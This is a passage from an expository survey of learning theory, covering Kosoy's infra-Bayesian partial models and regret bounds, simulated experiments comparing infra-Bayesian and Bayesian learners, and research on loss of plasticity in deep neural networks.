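Kosoy's 2024 thesis assumes that the connection is linear. Each hypothesis uses linear equations to specify the possible expected outcomes of each action, and nature may choose any distribution that satisfies the equations. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood take one road to the beach or another to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two roads can change unpredictably with the weather, the films on offer or the lights themselves.

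An ordinary bandit model doesn't fit, because the same timings can have different average results on different days. An adversarial linear bandit doesn't fit either, because drivers may suddenly change behaviour when a light's duration passes a threshold. A partial model can specify what stays constant and leave the division of traffic unspecified. Over $N$ days, Kosoy's algorithm then has a regret of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with the best timings for the worst traffic the model permits.

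The algorithm is an upper confidence bound method, which acts on the most favourable estimate that the data still allow. The learner does well if the estimate is right, and otherwise the lower-than-estimated results help correct it. Regret can be as low as logarithmic for some classes in which the best choice is clearly better than the rest.

Statistical estimation still works when Nature can react to the past. Successive outcomes are no longer independent, but the differences between outcomes and their expected values given the history still tend to cancel. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for such sequences, bounds the probability that these differences add up to a large total.

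However, the learner must usually observe more than its reward. In the traffic example, it sees the number of trips on each road. If it saw only one reward number, a linear equation could either fix the expected reward exactly or leave it unconstrained. A hypothesis that partly constrained the expected reward would need an inequality, such as "at least 0.3". Kosoy warns that simple problems with such inequalities often have poor regret bounds. The repaired three-arm learner avoids this difficulty because it has only two doubtful arms and can test both.

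### How much exploration a class requires

Appel and Kosoy study what determines the learning rate for a general class of partial models. In their framework, an action can be a complete policy for an episode and an outcome can be everything that happens during that episode, so the theory covers episodic reinforcement learning as well as bandits.

Suppose the learner has an estimate $\bar M$ of how the world responds and chooses its actions from a distribution $p$. Some model in the class may nearly match $\bar M$ in its predictions about those actions but predict a much higher reward for other actions. If that model is true, the learner has high regret and collects little evidence that the model is true. A good $p$ either earns enough reward to keep regret small or tests the models that predict higher reward.

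The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures how well the best $p$ can do this:

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_p\max_w\Big\{\mathbb E_{M\sim w,\,a\sim p}\big[V_M-v_{\bar M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb E_{M\sim w,\,a\sim p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The weights $w$ on the models in $\mathcal H$ add up to at most 1, and the expectations are sums weighted by $w$. $D$ is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The coefficient is "fuzzy" because a model that differs too much from the estimate still counts, but with less weight.

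For two credal sets, the distance is

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu).$$

It is zero whenever $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$, even if $\Phi$ is much larger. This asymmetry is necessary because a broad model isn't wrong when the environment shows only some of the behavior the model allows. An estimate of 0.3 for arm A has zero distance to "at least 0.3", but a squared distance of about 0.047 to hypothesis 1.

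Suppose the estimate in the three-arm problem is already correct. If the learner always pulled C, hypotheses 1 and 2 would fit its data perfectly while implying that a reward of 0.6 was available instead of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Pulling A and B with probability $x$ each lowers the expected reward by $0.2x$ per round but produces evidence against both hypotheses. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best compromise is to pull each of them in about 4.6% of rounds, which gives a coefficient of about 0.019. For small $\varepsilon$, the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

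Appel and Kosoy's main upper bound on regret is

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\text{estimation error},\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ is the coefficient for the least favourable estimate and $\beta$ limits the total inaccuracy of the learner's estimates. For a finite class, $\beta$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the estimation error is small enough, regret is therefore of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound. It doesn't match the upper one, but if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no learner can have regret of order $T^q$ for any $q$ below 1.

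The theorem is about rates of growth, and its constants are large. For the three-arm problem over a million rounds, with a permitted failure probability of one in a million, the upper bound is at least about 21,600 units, while the two tests designed for that problem lose about 62 units.

The estimates come from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each partial model has a bettor that bets against the market's forecast when the forecast doesn't fit the model. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth cannot grow. If the forecast kept contradicting a true model, that model's bettor would eventually have more money than the whole market, which is impossible. So the total error relative to a true model must stay small.

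A forecast can be accurate in this sense and still be too optimistic. Suppose that, according to a true model, an arm's reward is at least 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the market keeps forecasting 0.9, the forecast is consistent with the model but 0.1 too high in every round. The algorithm therefore includes a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever forecasts exceed the actual rewards.

For robust decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of order

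$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound, from Tian, Wang and colleagues, was of order $H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, but one factor of $H$ comes from a different assumption about the size of the rewards. If we remove that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With 10 states and 4 actions, that takes 40 million episodes.

The proof also shows that a useful model needs only one recommended action for each state and step, and a lower bound on that action's expected reward plus a suitable value for the next state. It doesn't have to constrain the other actions. Every robust decision process in the class has a simplified model of this kind, and low regret against the simplified model implies low regret against the original.

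### What a computer can learn in time

Appel and Kosoy's method isn't computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak described a special case that takes polynomial time in the problem's size and the number of rounds.

In this setting, arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and linear equations restrict the expected outcome for each arm. Regret grows as $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can guarantee slower growth. The bound also depends on how sharply the set of solutions cuts into the ball of outcomes. If the set barely touches the ball, a small error in an equation can greatly change which expected outcomes nature can choose.

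The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen. It treats outcomes far outside the ellipsoid as unlikely, so arms may at first look better than they are. The learner picks the arm with the best worst-case score and pulls it repeatedly. If the average outcome falls too far outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's volume, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with $T$. The learner does not need to discover outcomes that nature could produce but doesn't.

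A simpler version checks the average only at the end of each fixed-length block, and its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Checking after every observation reduces this to $\sqrt T$, because the learner can abandon an underperforming arm early. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard:

- The set of outcomes is a simplex instead of a ball. This is a serious restriction, since the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes form a simplex.
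- The set of arms is a general polytope with many faces. (If it is a simplex, the learner can treat the corners as a finite set of arms and use an algorithm for adversarial bandits.)
- The equations depend on the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis through a product of all three.

In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class for which this step is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner would not be enough.

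### Rewards in branches that did not happen

A learner with a credal set can also go wrong when it updates. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. The learner gets a reward of 1 if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, it guesses red or black and gets a reward of 1 if the guess is correct.

Before the draw, the plan to guess black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. The plan to guess red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which may have a probability of only 1/3, so the best plan is to guess black.

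Suppose the learner now finds out that the ball is not yellow. The obvious update is to condition every distribution in the credal set on this information. The probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the higher worst-case probability, so the learner abandons its plan, which lowers the reward it can guarantee before the draw from 2/3 to 1/3.

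The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping account of the reward that each distribution would have produced in the branch now ruled out. After event $E$, the learner scores action $a$ by

$$\min_{P}\Big(\mathbb E_P[r(a)\mathbf 1_E]+\mathbb E_P[g\,\mathbf 1_{\text{not }E}]\Big),$$

where $g$ is the reward in the ruled-out branch, and $\mathbf 1_E$ is 1 if $E$ happens and 0 otherwise. In the example, a distribution with few black balls has many yellow ones, so its second term is large. Black again scores 2/3 and red 1/3, and the learner keeps to its plan.

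For a Bayesian with a single distribution, the second term is the same for every action, so it has no effect. With a credal set, however, the best action after the news can depend on a reward that the learner can no longer receive. If yellow had paid nothing, guessing red would have been the best plan from the start. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, this rule is dynamically consistent, meaning that a learner has no reason to abandon its earlier plan. The rule is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler described earlier in different mathematical terms.

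The same extra term can express agnostic guarantees, which limit a learner's loss according to how far the truth is from its hypotheses. Take an ordinary bandit hypothesis $h$ under which the best arm has expected reward $V$. Allow any environment, but credit the learner with $d$ per round if, for every arm, the environment's outcome probabilities are within total variation distance $d$ of those under $h$, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $d$. Such a difference can lower an arm's expected reward by at most $d$, so the credit offsets the loss and the guaranteed value remains $V$.

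A learner with low regret against this extended model receives at least about $V-d$ per round without the credit. The best arm in the real environment yields at most $V+d$, so the learner's loss is at most about $2d$ per round. This bound is proportional to $d$, as one would hope when the model is nearly correct.

The lower bounds for linear models still apply to the rewritten guarantee, so a learner may need a huge number of rounds before its regret against the extended models is low. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the new form adds a useful notion of Bayes-optimality. This infra-Bayesian version implies an agnostic bound for a class of extended models that can be learned, which ordinary Bayes-optimality doesn't appear to do.

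### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A learner that prepares for the worst can still take advantage of a predictable opponent if its class includes sufficiently specific models. In the matching game, the minimax benchmark was only half the available reward, even against an opponent who always showed heads, because it came from a single, very broad model. Suppose the class also contains the model "the opponent shows heads with probability at least 0.9 in every round", which has a maximin value of 0.9. A learner with low regret throughout the class must then win about 90% of rounds against the opponent who always shows heads.

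Pessimism can also protect a learner from someone who predicts its choices. Suppose a quizmaster has two yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A correct answer wins 1.1, a wrong one loses 1, and the contestant may decline to play. If the choice of question doesn't depend on the answers, playing earns 0.05 on average. But a quizmaster who knows the answers and can predict the contestant's guesses will ask a question the contestant gets wrong whenever there is one, which is three quarters of the time. The contestant then loses 0.475 per game on average. A pessimistic learner will decline to play if its partial model fixes the probabilities of the answers but leaves the choice of question open.

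The objection is stronger when a model allows a disaster after every action. Its maximin value is then the value of the disaster, and any behaviour satisfies the guarantee. It is easy to include a true model in the class, since the model in which anything can happen is true of every environment. It is harder to find a class that contains, for each environment the learner may meet, a true model with a high maximin value. For the three-arm learner, someone had to know or guess that C's payout could be predicted separately from the other two.

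### Windfalls and remaining triggers

Matolcsi considers these guarantees an improvement on classical theory, but they leave gaps. For example, a maximin guarantee sets a minimum only for the total reward. Suppose the only true partial model is that arm C yields at least 0.4, while C actually yields 0.7. The learner could spend about 43% of its rounds on an arm that yields nothing and still average 0.4.

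In his own example, a learner has burned its hand on a hot stove many times and knows that the stove always burns. Then the rain stops and the learner finds a coin, and no hypothesis in its class explains so much good luck. Its total reward is now above the guaranteed level, so the regret bound does not prevent it from touching the stove again.

Kosoy replied that the bound may permit this, but a natural algorithm would have no reason to do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that is still plausible and follows the best policy under that hypothesis, so it touches the stove only if some plausible hypothesis makes that worthwhile. Some exploration of this kind is necessary for learning. Matolcsi granted that the problem may be unavoidable, but still found it strange that good weather could void a guarantee about a stove whose effects the learner already knew. Kosoy's reply depends on a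 property of particular algorithms that the regret bound does not capture.

Kosoy then considered a stricter requirement, that the learner converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise enters the environment. This would rule out careless behaviour after good luck. Kosoy withdrew the simplest version of this requirement because two partial models can both be true without sharing an optimal policy.

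Another proposal adds hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world is, such as "events unrelated to the stove cause an average loss of at most 0.2 per round", so that ordinary luck fits one of them. Matolcsi finds the average hard to define. An average over fixed periods fails in a world where the runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer. An average over the learner's whole life makes the hypothesis depend on how long that life is, and the learner may then have to spend half of it testing the hypothesis.

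Triggers also return when observations carry penalties. Suppose the learner loses 1 point for playing Y and 10 points for observing a 1, and the class contains only partial models of bandits. If nature can keep up the alternating sequence, it can also show a 1 every round, and the learner would then lose 10 points per round. With the alternating sequence and the Y moves it triggers, the learner loses an average of only 6 per round. If nature can't keep up the sequence, the trigger soon fails. In both cases, playing Y on that sequence adds little regret, so it is compatible with the guarantee.

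A richer class helps here because it can include a model in which every round divisible by 4 or 9 shows a 0 and the other rounds are unconstrained. The square-free sequence is consistent with this model, although no finite-state description could generate it exactly. Under the model, a learner that always plays X loses at most 6.67 points per round. A learner that plays Y on the square-free sequence loses about 7.08 points per round. The trigger now causes a regret of about 0.41 per round, so a learner with low regret for this model can't have the trigger.

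The true description covers only part of the pattern, but that is enough to rule out the bad behaviour. Matolcsi finds this promising but doubts that anyone will soon be able to identify a class of partial models broad enough for the real world and small enough for a learner to use. The Morse messages that deceived a Bayes-optimal learner can also deceive an infra-Bayesian one if its prior strongly favours partial models in which the messages are true.

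Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable, partly because deep learning works in many different domains with fairly simple algorithms. That success suggests a mathematical explanation exists. This is a reason to look for such a prior, but nobody has yet shown that one exists.

Partial models do not solve the separate problem of traps. Every ordinary environment is also a partial model, so the earlier pair of environments in which one first move was ruinous is still an unlearnable class. The known positive results for partial models with finitely many hidden states assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, whatever nature does within the model.

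The theory is also far from current practice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which studies simulated learners, notes that comparatively little work has used the mathematics to build concrete agents. None of the regret bounds above applies to a learner that represents its partial models with a large neural network.

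## Experiments with learners in simulated environments

Simulations can test learners that the theorems don't cover, but only for a limited time and in environments someone chose to build. Two kinds of simulation bear on Kosoy's remark: a few small bandit experiments that compare infra-Bayesian learners with ordinary Bayesian ones, and a much larger body of work in which neural networks are trained for far longer than usual.

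### A bandit with a dangerous arm

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents a working learner that picks the action with the best worst-case value. As a check, the researchers first gave it a single precise prior, which left no worst case to consider. On four two-armed bandits, its choices and regret exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian learner.

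In the main experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the learner doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian learner starts with some probability that its world is risky. The infra-Bayesian learner assigns no such probability and prepares for the worse case, although it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is which. The learners in the table are greedy, meaning they always take the action that currently looks best.

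| Share of risky worlds | Learner | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The reported losses imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that each pull of the dangerous arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. Such a pull would then earn 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm. A catastrophe never happens in a safe world, so the first one proves to the Bayesian learner that its world is risky. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the observed 65%, which suggests that the learner with the bad prior usually kept pulling the dangerous arm until a catastrophe happened. Thompson sampling with the same prior did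 hardly any better, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5% and a median regret of 595.2.

This experiment doesn't test non-realizability, the paper's motivation, because the Bayesian learner's class contained both kinds of world and gave the true one positive weight. The learner failed because its prior probability of a risky world was too low. Once a greedy learner knows which arm pays more, it avoids that arm if it puts the probability of a risky world above 4%, because the expected loss from catastrophes then outweighs the extra 0.4 per pull. The prior therefore didn't need to be accurate, and 10% would have been enough. The result fits the earlier bound for Bayes-optimal learners, which gets weaker in any environment as that environment's prior weight shrinks, although a greedy learner isn't exactly Bayes-optimal.

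In mostly safe worlds, the learners' ranking reverses. The infra-Bayesian learner's regret of 39.6 means that it typically pulled the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. Pulling that arm gives no evidence about whether the other one is dangerous, so the learner can keep avoiding the other arm forever, much as AIXI did with a dogmatic prior. The dangerous arm isn't strictly a trap, because a learner can lose 1,000 units and still do well afterwards.

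### Payout ranges and predictors

Another experiment in the same paper uses two arms whose payout probabilities may change in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian learner always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, the first arm would have paid an average of 0.7 while the second pays 0.4, so the learner loses 0.3 per round relative to the better arm. The Bayesian learners in this test were each certain of one extreme combination of payout probabilities. A learner that is certain the first arm is better always pulls it, and can lose 0.5 per round if that arm pays 0.3 while the second would have paid 0.8.

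The researchers note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted payouts would also have chosen the second arm. The comparison therefore shows that unwarranted certainty can reduce an agent's payout, but it hardly shows that worst-case reasoning is better than Bayesian reasoning. Neither learner learns anything in this test, and the infra-Bayesian one would stay with the second arm no matter how often the first arm paid more.

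They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the learner's choice. Taking only that box gives a reward of 10 if the predictor predicted this and 0 otherwise. Taking a second box as well always adds 1. The predictor reads the learner's policy before the learner acts, so the reward depends on both the policy and the action, which the standard definition of an environment doesn't allow. The infra-Bayesian learner took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal. But the experimenters had given it the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested its decision rule and involved no learning.

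A sharper test would resemble the earlier three-arm problem, where every precise hypothesis is false and the learner has to find out which partial hypothesis is true. So far, the implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Most practical reinforcement learners instead use neural networks, which have their own difficulties.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

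A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the current error. One would expect such a network to keep adapting as long as the updates continue.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether a network becomes worse at learning over a long series of small tasks, which they made from a standard collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learns to tell apart a different pair of categories, such as cats and houses. It goes through 1,200 training images 250 times, and they then test it on 200 others. The 1,000 categories give about half a million pairs. Later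 pairs are no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning.

Early on, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which cannot combine features in complex ways, and at some step sizes they were worse. Dohare and colleagues call this "loss of plasticity". It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its skill at old tasks.

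In a second test, they introduced 100 categories of images five at a time and kept training a network on all the categories so far. Up to 40 categories, the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same images, so its earlier training helped. With all 100 categories, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch, which a shorter experiment would have missed if it had stopped at 40 categories.

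The predictions in these tests don't influence which images come next. Dohare and colleagues also tested a learner that acts, by having it control a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which earns reward mainly for moving forward. The learner used PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps using recent experience. Every 2 million time steps, the experimenters changed the friction between the feet and the floor, by up to a factor of 100, so the ant had to relearn how to walk. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Modified versions lost reward at each change but recovered.

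The result with constant friction is more informative because the environment stayed the same, although the learner's own behaviour kept changing the data it received. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Researchers usually stop this kind of experiment at around 3 million steps, just before the collapse.

This is a good example of an online learner that fails to be an effective agent because of its algorithm. The network had already walked well, so its class contained a decent policy. With constant friction, the lower bounds for changing environments don't explain the loss. A modified algorithm with the same kind of network kept improving throughout the 50 million steps. Loss of plasticity is only part of the explanation, because the ant must first have forgotten how to walk. The loss of plasticity then kept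 it from relearning.

The experiment provides little evidence about the theorems on irreversible actions, because every episode starts from a standard position and no fall is permanent. A finite simulation also can't show whether regret is sublinear, or confirm a lower bound that covers every algorithm. Nobody knows the optimal policy for the ant, so the learner's regret is unknown. The comparison with better learners is enough to identify a fault, but not to measure how much of the remaining loss is avoidable.

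### What changes inside the network

The learning rule stays the same across tasks, and only the weights change. They start as small random numbers, and after some training they are whatever suited the last task. Dohare and colleagues found that three changes in the weights and units accompany the loss of plasticity.

Some units go dormant. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If an update pushes the sum below zero for every input the network receives, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect on the error, so gradient descent doesn't change them and the unit can't recover by itself. In a series of 800 tasks with handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units went dormant in this way.

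The weights also grow, which tends to slow learning. Larger weights can widen the differences in how sharply the error curves along different directions in weight space. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The step size has to stay below 0.02, or the steps in the steep direction will overshoot by more each time. In the flat direction, each step then covers less than 2% of the remaining distance, so halving that distance takes more than 30 steps.

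Finally, the units become redundant. The effective rank of a layer measures how many independent patterns its units produce. Let $p_1,\ldots,p_q$ be the layer's singular values, which describe the strength of each independent pattern, divided by their sum. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{q}p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern accounts for 97% and three others for 1% each, the effective rank is only about 1.2. A low rank may be fine for the current task, but it leaves the learner with little to build on in the next one. Each task then tends to end with a lower rank than the one before.

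The popular optimiser Adam made the collapse worse. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, a new gradient counts for 10% of the first average, but its square counts for only 0.1% of the second. If a much larger gradient arrives, the numerator becomes about 0.1 times that gradient and the denominator about 0.03 times, so the step is about three times the normal maximum. If the large gradients continue for a dozen updates, the step grows to more than six times that maximum. Using the same decay rate for both averages prevents these oversized steps. In the ant experiments, this change made the collapse less severe but didn't stop it.

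These changes correlate with loss of plasticity but don't fully explain it. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, increased the loss of plasticity even though all three measures stayed about the same as in ordinary training.

### Too much learning from early data

A network can lose its ability to learn long before its 2,000th task. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how learners tend to overfit early experience, which damages later learning. The learners in the paper store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, so they use the earliest data most often.

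In an extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, and the experimenters updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone. Training then continued normally, but the robot still hadn't recovered after almost a million new data points.

An online learner can collect the data it needs and still be unable to learn from it. Nikishin and colleagues took a learner that performed badly because it made nine updates per step, and gave its replay buffer to a new copy with random weights. The new copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the original learner's failure can't be explained by a bad policy collecting bad data.

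That distinguishes primacy bias from most of the earlier examples. The hasty learner in the two-armed bandit lacked the data that would have corrected it, and the overconfident manager had beliefs that fitted her data exactly. Theorems about misspecified Bayesian learners don't describe this failure, because they apply to learners that weigh all their evidence by Bayes' rule. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this, since its result depends on the order of the data and on the network's weights when the data arrived.

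### Resets and other remedies

The remedy that Nikishin and colleagues propose is to reset some or all of a network's layers to random weights from time to time, while keeping the replay buffer. They tried it with three algorithms, using Atari games for one and simulated robots for the others:

| Algorithm and tasks | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
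| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | 569 | 762 |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the results. Performance drops after each reset, but it can recover within a few thousand steps because the buffer still holds the old experience. Emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance. A learner with little or no stored data would have to start from scratch after a complete reset. Even a short relapse into clumsy behaviour could damage a real robot near a staircase.

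Dohare and colleagues avoid this by resetting only a few units at a time. Their method, "continual backpropagation", keeps a running score for each unit based on the size of its output and its outgoing weights. It occasionally replaces the lowest-scoring unit with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output, and it can't be replaced for a period, which gives it time to become useful. In one experiment, the method replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.

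With this method, the network kept its ability to learn throughout 5,000 photograph tasks. It also benefited from earlier learning, reaching its best accuracy on the last task after ten passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a completely reset network. The ant also needed a mild penalty on large weights. Without the method, only a strong penalty prevented the ant's collapse, and a strong penalty kept it from finding better ways to walk. Combining the method with a mild penalty worked better, but performance was sensitive to how often the method replaced units.

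Another approach is to change the network's units. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two standard algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, lose the ability to learn when their tasks keep changing. Replacing ReLUs with a variant called CReLUs reduced the problem, but the learners still couldn't make good use of past experience. Continual backpropagation has a similar limitation, because it scores units only by their usefulness for current data and may discard one that would be useful if an old task returned.

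Remedies can also interfere with each other. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained learners on three simulated control tasks while adding noise to their observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations got noisier. But resets combined with layer normalisation, another common remedy, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest settings, the learners failed mostly because their value estimates, which they learn partly from their own estimates for later states, became unstable, rather than because they gradually lost plasticity.

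### Causes, scale and the pace of change

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory with two causal mechanisms, based on the observation that in reinforcement learning the loss function changes with every update, so each update in effect begins a new task. That would help explain why the ant failed on a floor that never changed. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) find that how random a PPO policy's actions are has a significant effect. In their view, nobody has clearly identified the causal mechanisms yet.

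Larger networks lose plasticity later. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables that represent words. The models cycled repeatedly through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each at a time. At intervals, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how fast it learned.

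At first, most of the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse. For a model with $P$ parameters, the decline begins after about

$$1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

languages, counting repeats. Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a start after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this is consistent with earlier work, in which billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. It is still an extrapolation to three times the size of their largest model, and the changes they measured were small. In the 314-million model, the early improvement was a little over 1.5%.

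In a repeat of the test, three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together from the start also lost plasticity, although the character of the data never changed. None of the usual correlates of plasticity loss explained the results well. For example, the 12-million-parameter model had some of the worst losses, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. These models only predict text, so the study provides no direct evidence about learners that choose actions.

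Sudden changes seem to make the problem worse. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) took four series of tasks and blended each task into the next, for instance by mixing old and new training data in slowly shifting proportions. The networks lost much less plasticity than when the tasks changed abruptly. Training is like descending into a valley in a landscape where height represents error. If the landscape shifts slightly, the network is still on the slopes of the same valley and can follow it. A sudden change may leave the network nearest to a different valley, whose lowest point still has high error. Liu and Mou prove a version of this, assuming that the landscape is smooth and the valley curves upward enough around its lowest point.

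An online learner can fail even when its environment changes slowly, as one experiment by Dohare and colleagues indicates. A fixed network with 100 hidden units generated the correct answers, and a learner with only five hidden units had to predict them. From time to time, one of several slow-changing input bits flipped. With all six types of unit they tried, the learner's error fell at first and then rose again. With ReLUs, it rose to the level of a linear model's error.

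This small test combines the two conditions in Kosoy's remark. No choice of weights makes the learner exactly right, and the best approximation depends on which inputs it is currently receiving. Some error was unavoidable for such a small network, but the later increase in error came from the training method, since the set-up did not make later inputs harder than earlier ones.

### When the world is always bigger than the learner

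That test deliberately gave the learner too few units. According to the "big world hypothesis", real learners are always in a similar position. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the idea to Javed and Sutton (2024). An agent in a world much larger than itself may be unable to represent the best fixed policy, so it should keep adapting an approximate policy to its current circumstances. On this view, non-realizability is permanent, however much data the agent collects.

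Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a definite objective, in which the learner should maximize its average reward over an unlimited time, subject to a limit on its computation. They point out that regret per round then typically never goes to zero, and that continual adaptation can increase reward even in an environment that never changes.

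Suppose a robot works in a building with ten wings of 100 rooms each. Every room has two switches, one of which earns a reward of 1, and the right switch never changes. The robot makes 10,000 visits in one wing before it moves to the next, but it can remember the right switch for only 100 rooms. A robot that fills its memory in the first wing and then stops learning always chooses correctly in that wing but only half the time in the others, so it loses 0.45 per visit on average. A robot that overwrites its memory in each new wing has to guess once per room, so it loses about 50 units of reward per wing, or 0.005 per visit.

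The second robot is nearly optimal, but it never finishes learning and its regret grows forever. With enough memory for 1,000 rooms, it would lose about 500 units once and nothing after that. A fair assessment therefore compares a learner with the best policy its own hardware could run. It also shouldn't count all forgetting as a defect because, as Kumar and colleagues argue, a learner loses nothing by forgetting information it will never need again.

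Lewandowski and colleagues devised a test in which a learner of any size is too small. The learner tries to predict its own stream of actions. Its score is the prediction error it would have made if its predictor had stopped learning, minus the error it makes while learning continues. To score well, it has to keep acting in ways that its current predictor would get wrong but can quickly learn to predict. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero.

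Deep networks with ReLUs couldn't maintain a good score and eventually produced actions with no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, kept adapting. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave, and adding layers raised the score considerably. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also reports theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity.

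Linear networks can represent only linear functions, however many layers they have. A designer may therefore have to choose between a rich hypothesis class that the learner gradually becomes unable to search and a poor one that it can search indefinitely. The Fourier features in that paper's title are an attempt to get some of the richness and some of the lasting ability to search. Regret bounds for a hypothesis class don't reveal this trade-off if they assume that the learner can always find the best-fitting member.

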